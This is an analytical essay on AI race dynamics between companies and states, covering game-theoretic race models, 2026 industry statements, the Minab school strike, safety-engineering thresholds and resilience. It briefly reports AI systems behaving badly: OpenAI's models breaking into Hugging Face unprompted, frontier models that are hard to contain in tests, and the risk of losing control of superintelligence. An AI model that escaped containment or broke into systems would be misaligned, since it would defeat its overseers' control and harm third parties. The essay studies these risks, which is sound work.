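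Liability law can make a developer pay for some of the harm its model causes, but competition still weakens the case for delaying a dangerous model. The developer loses more sales by delaying, because customers who would otherwise have waited can buy from a competitor. The delay also prevents less harm, because the competitor may release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. A regulator who examines one product at a time will miss both effects, since they depend on what other developers do.

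### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this pressure with a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

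A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong. But a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01. It loses only 0.005, because its own carelessness matters only in the half of cases where it wins. So it cuts safety, and so does the other team. As they do, winning becomes less valuable, and with *n* teams they stop at

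*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than that. Here the result is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team still wins half the time, so neither has gained on the other, but the average payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when one feature of the example changes at a time:

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
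|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Capability counts for more (*µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every case, risk falls when teams are less hostile to each other and when success depends more on skill than on haste. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take the risk, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

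Information about rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Suppose enmity is 0.5, meaning that a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own, and the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. The leader can keep its safety level at 0.4. To overtake, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety level below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20% chance of success. It gains nothing by doing so, because the leader's 40% chance of success is worth as much to it as a 20% chance of its own. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1.

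This is not a strong argument for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can undermine the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. The zeros in the table also depend on the assumption that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough, and no AI developer knows how to achieve that.

### When a laggard gambles

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing over many rounds, so a state can wait until it understands the technology better. Knowledge has three levels, and in each round a state has some chance of moving up one. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it reaches the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a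 disaster that hurts both states. At the top level, no risk of disaster remains. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

Suppose both states are at the second level. If they wait, each has an even chance of mastering the technology first, so each expects to lose *e*/2 on average. Deploying the weaker version is worthwhile if

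(chance that it ends the race) × *e*/2 > chance that it causes a disaster

If an AI system has a 40% chance of ending the race, including a 5% chance of disaster, a state with an enmity of 0.6 will deploy it, because 0.4 times half its enmity is 0.12, which is more than the 0.05 chance of disaster. A state with an enmity of 0.2 will wait, because the same calculation gives only 0.04.

A state that has fallen behind can deploy only a version of the technology that it barely understands. It will hold back if it could accept its rival's victory, or if its technology is too poor to have much chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might. If the laggard is hostile and its technology is good enough to give it a chance of winning, the leader may take more risk too, to end the race before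 the laggard causes a disaster.

Such a race can become safer when the laggard gets closer to the leader, because the laggard can then get the same performance with less risk. But the danger rises if the laggard previously had no hope of winning. Theft of model weights could increase the danger in this way, by giving a state that had stayed out of the race a chance to win by taking risks.

Better safety knowledge can also increase the danger. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version a state can build has a 22% chance of causing a disaster, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. The chance of the race ending in disaster is then about 4%. If researchers reduce the 22% to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and the chance of the race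 ending in disaster rises to about 17%. Even a reduction to 5% would leave the race slightly more dangerous than it was at 22%.

Taking more risk because a technology has become safer is called risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster after fitting better brakes. It gives some support to Imbrie and Kania's worry that helping a rival with AI safety might lead it to deploy military systems sooner. Armed forces have mostly kept fully autonomous weapons out of the field for fear of terrible mistakes, and Stafford and colleagues think a partial improvement in safety could change that. But safety research is more likely to help when states are very hostile to each other, because they would deploy their most powerful systems anyway. Nobody can measure the model's quantities for real AI systems, so it shows that safety research can backfire, but not how often.

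### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the case for racing one step further, to superintelligence. They accept two assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

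- **War.** If rivals' spies could get into the project, the rivals would keep pace and the lead would disappear. If not, they might attack it.
- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat any country's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. A decisive lead would probably require very fast progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country's courts and legislature, so an American victory might not save American democracy.

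Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears the other will race.

Suppose two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (The table in the paper has the last two numbers the wrong way round, which would make restraint the better choice in every case.) If a state believes with probability *q* that its rival will hold back, it should do the same when

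10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*)

That is true whenever *q* is above 1/9 (about 11%). Inspections that are far from perfect could therefore still keep both states out of a race, as Katzke and Futerman argue.

However, this depends heavily on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 12, each state would race even if it were certain that the other would not. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they can't show that racing alone is worth so little. If the winner would gain a decisive advantage, a race is more dangerous, but winning it is also more valuable.

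In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include both effects. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing to make the technology safe carries none. In a simplified version of their model, two equally capable states value a safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0 and a catastrophe at −*C*. If both pause, each still has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. If only one pauses, the other wins the race, and its expected value is 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Racing alone is therefore better than pausing together if *C* is below about 2.3, meaning that leaders think a catastrophe is less than 2.3 times as bad as a safe victory is good. In that case the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *C* is higher, they are in a trust dilemma.

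If the advantage were less decisive than Katzke and Futerman assume, so that a rival's victory was worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to about 0.7 and states would find it easier to hold back. Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to race is strongest when states are nearly level, and that a cautious leading state may pause while one that is behind keeps racing.

In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. If it stops, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. It would have reason to stop only if an agreement reduced the chance of China developing superintelligence to below 10%.

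Governments are also unlikely to be well informed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build it. If China isn't racing, the United States has less to fear from slowing down, and could start the race it fears by announcing one. But leaders who don't believe in superintelligence will also underestimate the danger of losing control of it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues well against the idea that winning would make a country safe, but it doesn't show that governments would choose restraint, because that depends on how much they fear a catastrophe.

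### Spending a lead on safety

Some people want to race because they think a lead would let them be careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that on making its AI safe. He favoured export controls to create that lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their advantage in computing power. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, a leader is safer the further ahead it is, when its rivals know its position.

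The lead may be too small for a six-month delay. Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a delay that long could use up most or all of a closed developer's lead over anyone who can download an open model. A company also can't use all of its country's lead if it has a close domestic rival. Suppose an American developer is eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor but only one month ahead of another American company. On its own it can delay by only a month before losing its lead, but the two American companies could delay for several months if they agreed to slow down together.

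Amodei has since moved towards this view. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, but wrote that limiting the pace of progress would require agreement among companies, in some cases with government support because of legal obstacles. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to show the failures that researchers need to study. Today's models do show them, Amodei writes, so developers could use another year or two to study them and greatly reduce the risk.

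A leading company may also influence its competitors. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practices. However, Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that races to build a lead may therefore make its rivals faster and have less time than it expected.

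### RAND's five races

Safety could also help a country compete. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes five races between countries: to develop AGI, to adopt AI throughout the economy, to dominate the global AI market, to use AI for military and intelligence purposes, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety that ends in disaster. The first country to develop AGI will collect the benefits over years, and accidents, misuse and disruption will reduce them. Jackson argues that countries should therefore compete for the largest net benefit.

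Suppose one country gets advanced AI two years before another. It gains 100 a year from the technology but loses 40 a year to AI incidents, for a net benefit of 60. The second country also gains 100 a year but is better prepared and loses only 20, for a net benefit of 80. Eight years after the first country started, both have accumulated 480, and from then on the second is ahead.

This gives even a government that cares only about winning a good reason to protect hospitals and power companies. The argument is weaker if the first country can use its two years to stop the second from competing at all, as supporters of a race to superintelligence expect. It also covers only the harm a country suffers itself. If half of the first country's 40 fell on foreigners, its net benefit would be 80 a year, and the better-prepared country would never catch up. Strategic AI safety is mostly about harm to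 foreigners, so a government can't rely on self-interest alone to deal with it.

### How the companies behaved in 2026

When Anthropic loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping model training while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). The new policy committed Anthropic to matching its rivals' safety efforts. This commitment keeps Anthropic from falling below its rivals, but also makes its precautions depend partly on theirs.

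In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI: "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

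People who say they would slow down if others did sound as if they are in a trust dilemma. But a company that intended to race could say the same, since the statement doesn't commit it to anything until the others agree. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved safety well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. OpenAI has also promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

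OpenAI's two pauses, of two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, are better evidence, because the company gave something up. It is evidently willing to lose some time when its own models have just caused an incident and it can see what to fix. But it released GPT-6 Astra between the pauses and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Neither pause was long enough to show whether OpenAI would hold back if that meant losing its place to a competitor.

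Researchers and other employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026) that they feared executives would put profits first. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

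The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these views are. But senior staff have said similar things publicly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, but wrote that it has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and isn't clearly on track to have one.

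OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Mills also reports a debate about keeping future frontier models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse, but it might not slow the race much, because a company could still use its best model to build the next one. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Stafford and colleagues' warning about safety research also applies here. If a company keeps a dangerous model back, a partial fix might persuade executives to release it, exposing the public to a new risk.

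## How does it relate to alignment research and accident prevention?

Developers who call for a slower race mostly want the time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda from a conference with participants from 11 countries, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". Accident prevention starts from the harm instead. Safety engineers look at a system where people use it, ask what could go wrong, and try to prevent the failure or limit the damage.

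If a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations, an alignment researcher wants to know whether the agent is trying to get patients treated in the right order or has learned to make the waiting list look short. A safety engineer also wants to know whether the staff have a printed list in case the agent goes down. Neither would normally ask whether the system could harm another country, which is Castro's question.

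Both fields borrow terms from systems engineering. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification was what people needed. If a company tells a customer-service agent to keep calls short and the agent hangs up on everyone, the agent passes verification but fails validation. Much alignment research deals with goals that are hard to write down without leaving such a loophole.

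### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote the best-known account of accidents in complex technology, *Normal Accidents* (1984). One of his main cases was Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

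Perrow argued that accidents will happen sooner or later in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that each failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex.

Financial markets had an accident of this kind on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes as automated traders reacted to one another. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Rival armed forces could one day have AI systems that react to each other just as fast, with no central authority able to pause them.

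Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she discusses the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs unfolded with a jolt during the descent, the sensors registered the jolt as a landing, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs, sensors and software had each worked as specified, but the designers had failed to make the software ignore a landing signal that arrived too early.

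Software can also be sound in one setting and dangerous in another. Epic, an American hospital software company, had a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the tool missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had no goals that could have conflicted with the doctors', so alignment research would not have helped.

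Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because no design would make them safe enough. Leveson is more hopeful that good design and management can prevent accidents. A similar disagreement divides people who want to halt frontier AI from people who want to engineer it better.

### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Most analysts used to sort the dangers of AI into unintended accidents and deliberate misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk, where a technology changes people's situation so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. They illustrate it with the First World War. On one account of its origins, which historians dispute, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused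 them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how much the risk would have fallen if one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might have prevented an accident, and better locks might have stopped a criminal. But if anyone in the same position would have made the same choice, replacing that person would do little to reduce the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

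An event can fall into more than one category. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that if it was oversensitive, the car would look worse than competitors' cars. Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project at the time. A technical fix alone would not have removed the pressure to make the car look good.

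The scheme has no clear place for negligence. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and misuse. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. A developer that skipped its tests because its rivals did would therefore have a reason to prefer the word "structural" to avoid blame.

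The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use and malfunctions correspond closely to misuse and accidents, and malfunctions include both bias and loss of control. "Systemic" sounds like "structural", but the category is less useful for thinking about states. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* summarises the report's systemic risks as problems such as lost jobs, market concentration, environmental damage and threats to privacy. The February 2026 edition of the report keeps the three categories and concentrates its systemic risks on labour markets and human autonomy. An arms race, or a government's fear of a first strike, has no obvious place in either list.

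Strategic AI safety cuts across all of these categories, because each contains harms that threaten other states and harms that don't:

| | Could threaten another state | Threatens no other state |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | An agent breaks into a foreign ministry's servers to find the answers to a test | An agent books the wrong hotel |
| Misuse | A terrorist designs a pathogen with a model's help | A pupil has a chatbot write an essay |
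| Structural risk | AI that can track submarines tempts nuclear powers to strike early | Shops replace their cashiers because competitors have |

Castro's examples are all accidents or misuse. He doesn't mention the submarine case, although it may be the most strategic of the six. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that a war that began this way might not involve any AI in the fighting. They also worry that each government may feel it has to hack its rival's networks before a crisis begins. A definition that covers only AI failures and misuse will miss both dangers.

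### What technical safety cannot do alone

The Singapore Consensus calls technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient" for the overall safety of AI. They are necessary partly because a government can only keep promises about AI systems it can control. For example, two governments might agree to keep their AI agents out of each other's power grids, but neither could reliably honor the agreement if its agents sometimes broke out of their test environments.

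If alignment research succeeded so completely that a model did exactly what its government ordered, an aggressor would gain a soldier that never refuses. Human soldiers sometimes refuse, as an elite KGB unit did in August 1991 when it was told to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Even a peaceful government with such a model would alarm its neighbours, because the model would be useful in an attack and they could not be sure who would be giving it orders in five years.

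Training the model to refuse offensive missions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, would be better for neighbouring countries if they could confirm that it had been done. But armed forces may not want a model that might refuse their orders, and a government that controls the weights could retrain the model or use another. "Alignment" can mean obedience to the user, to the developer or to some wider set of values, and the consequences for other countries differ greatly depending on which is meant.

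Strategic safety doesn't always require technical safety. A recipe app that gives the wrong oven temperature every day doesn't threaten any country's security. Reliability matters strategically when a system can do something dangerous or has access to something important.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to a reconstruction by the Associated Press (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the strike had killed at least 165 civilians, many of them children, and that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. A UN mission later counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*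 (2026).

The school had its own website and stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. An American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, but the people who needed the note never saw it because their computer systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported a preliminary finding that officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated data.

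The role of AI is much less clear. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapons. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with its help, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven at the time and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

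According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, and notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A Pentagon review reportedly attributed the strike to old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings as of late November.

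Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Both statements could be true without settling whether software contributed to the strike, because a person who approves a target on a screen depends on the information it displays.

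The staffing cuts may be a more important explanation than the speed of the software. A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but checking each for half an hour would have taken 500 hours, or 63 people each working one eight-hour shift, which a large military could have provided. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets beforehand.

Armed forces have made similar mistakes without AI. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had given the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases used to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and many Chinese people never believed the bombing was an accident.

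Better alignment would probably not have saved the school in Minab, because a model can do exactly what officers ask with data that is ten years out of date. Using AI to check the target might have saved it, for example by comparing old and new satellite images or finding the school's website. Officials told the New York Times that bombing the school was "human error" whatever the investigation found about AI. Investigators following Leveson's approach would go on to ask why the 2019 note went unseen and who had cut the staff.

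The strike also has a structural side. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed. One of them, Steven Feldstein, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. If a government judges its commanders by the number of targets they hit, replacing one officer with a more careful one won't change much.

### Khlaaf and Myers West on lost thresholds

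Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, think that talk of national security is making AI less safe. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and their allies use a supposed arms race with China to justify rapid military adoption of AI. In doing so, they say, the companies replace the strict, quantified methods of safety engineering with vaguer ideas such as "alignment" and "capabilities", which they call "safety revisionism".

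The older methods begin with a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most one death a year per 10,000 people, about the risk people accept in daily life. He thought that technical experts should calculate the risk and that society should decide how much to accept.

Engineers then work out how reliable each safeguard has to be. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the public will accept an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. The emergency valve may then fail on at most one occasion in 2,000, or 0.05%. That puts it at level 3 on a standard scale of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs):

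| Level | How often the safeguard may fail when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | 10–100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1–1% | 100–1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1,000–10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 10,000–100,000 |

A monitor that misses one in every 100 destructive acts by an AI agent would be on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable in the companies' plans. A traditional safety case covers a specific application in a defined environment. AI developers have used the term for claims like "this model will not 'cause large-scale catastrophe'", without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability. In effect, they have also taken over the decision about how many deaths are acceptable.

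Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this loose usage has made safety easier to dismiss. Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety". But power plants are reliable largely because engineers took safety seriously.

Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism is most convincing where armed forces chain several models together. If software transcribes an intercepted call, translates it and picks out a suspect, and each step is right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time. They also cite an Israeli system that used mobile-phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area of Gaza, without accounting for phones that were switched off or children who had none.

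Castro's definition is open to the same objection, since "stable, predictable and secure" specifies no failure rate or use. However, he wants rivals to cooperate and does not ask armed forces to adopt AI faster. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat harmful autonomous behaviour by AI as speculative, which was easier to defend in April 2025 than after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### Safety engineering needs a specified use

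These methods don't suit general-purpose models well. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, such as the road layouts, speed limits and weather that a self-driving car will meet. The paper calls this downstream safety. Upstream safety, the usual concern with frontier models, covers dangers that go beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

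The calculation for the valve requires a known danger and a rough estimate of how often it arises. Nobody can list all the dangers of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use for different things, let alone estimate how often each will occur.

Khlaaf and Myers West would say this reply supports their own argument. Aviation regulators certify a particular design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. They would argue that a model with no specified purpose has not been shown to be safe for any use, and so should not be part of a weapons system.

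That is a good answer for defence ministries, which do choose specific uses. The Pentagon could have set a maximum error rate for Maven's target lists and checked a sample of targets against recent photographs. By O'Connor's account, American forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the war, so even a 0.1% error rate would have meant 13 wrong targets.

This answer is weaker for the dangers that worry Castro most. A model that breaks out during training, or helps a stranger with a pathogen, does so outside any approved use. Developers need upstream tests for those dangers, even if the results are less precise. They could still copy the engineers' habit of stating, before they see the results, what failure rate they will accept.

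### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that context matters, but draw a different lesson from it. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing. The text of an email that asks someone to open an attachment before a deadline is ordinary, and the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

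Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, at the points where attacks do damage. Email scanners, for example, can stop a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Developers should still attack their own models, but mainly to give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor would give this job to outsiders, because a company would rather not find dangers it can't fix.

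*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that a blanket rule is unhelpful because it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in its surroundings. This seems right, and the argument is stronger now that models act as agents. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has enough information to recognise the crime, though a careful criminal could hide it by dividing the work among several models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without any user asking them to. Better training might have prevented this, and a better-isolated environment would have prevented it however the models were trained.

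Narayanan and Kapoor limited their claim mainly to misuse and wrote that it applied less strongly to accidents. Events since then have given them mixed support. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws. That judgement is harder to defend now that attackers have used cheap open models in the autumn of 2026. But Britain's cyber agency thought that good security practice, a defence outside the model, would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

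### The case for resilience

If defences outside the model matter so much, governments should spend more on them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made an early version of this argument. It proposed that society repeatedly look for ways to avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them and repair the damage, with examples ranging from election manipulation to cyberterrorism.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want such resilience to become central. They see alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences, and call resilience the most neglected part. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also describe institutions, the established ways in which people organise knowledge, work and government, as an important source of stability that needs reform, whereas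 Castro looks for stability in the AI systems themselves.

The strongest reason to agree with them is that models are widely available, so criminals can choose the one with the weakest safeguards. A hospital that installs its software updates is harder to attack whichever model the criminals use, and this protection doesn't depend on proof that a rival's models are safe.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* presents resilience as an alternative to drastic measures such as restricting what companies may release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Part of the reason may be that a minister can publicly announce a ban, while few people notice when resilience makes a ransomware attack fail.

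Resilience is a poor substitute for safer models when the damage is fast and irreversible. Better ventilation and quicker vaccines would reduce deaths from an engineered pathogen, but they take years to put in place and would not save everyone. It therefore makes sense to also restrict the help models give with engineering pathogens, even if that only delays an attack.

Preparations to survive an attack can also alarm a rival. In the 1970s some American analysts took Soviet civil defence as a sign that Moscow expected to survive a nuclear war and might be willing to start one. A government that protected only its command bunkers and military data centres could raise similar suspicions today, while one that updated the computers in rural hospitals would be unlikely to.

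## Can rival states work together on it?

A government can secure its own hospitals' computers without asking anyone. It can't look inside a foreign developer's models, or establish alone why one of them broke into its networks. Castro thinks American and Chinese researchers could work together on such problems in several ways:

- They could keep shared records of incidents, such as a model writing malicious code, and report vulnerabilities to each other.
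- They could hold joint red-team exercises, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. These could take place under academic or international supervision, with strict protection for companies' intellectual property.
- They could do joint research on detecting and containing misuse, for example on how to judge the security of the computers that run a model.

Each country would keep its own laws. Castro also writes that the work would not need "trust or political alignment, only technical competence and coordination".

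Engineers can compare test results even if their governments regulate AI differently. The work requires trust only when the recipients can't check what they receive. If Chinese researchers report a flaw in a widely used program, American engineers may be able to reproduce it that afternoon. But the Americans would have no similar way to test a claim by Chinese officials that an AI agent entered a Pentagon network by mistake, so they would have to decide whether to believe it.

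Information that is easy to check can still be dangerous to share. For example, attackers can use a software flaw until somebody fixes it. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that this helps state hackers. American intelligence agencies also keep some of the flaws they find for their own use. Researchers could wait for a fix before telling the other side, which is safer but less helpful.

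### Reactors, pandemics and weapons laboratories

Castro compares AI safety to reactor safety, pandemic surveillance and exchanges between American and Soviet laboratories. In each case, governments shared a good deal with countries they distrusted but withheld important information.

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, a Swedish power station detected the fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. That August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a surprisingly frank account of it. But they put most of the blame on the operators and played down a flaw in the control rods, which Soviet engineers had noticed at another plant in 1983. The treaty that followed in September requires governments to report reactor accidents that could spread radiation abroad, but lets them decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

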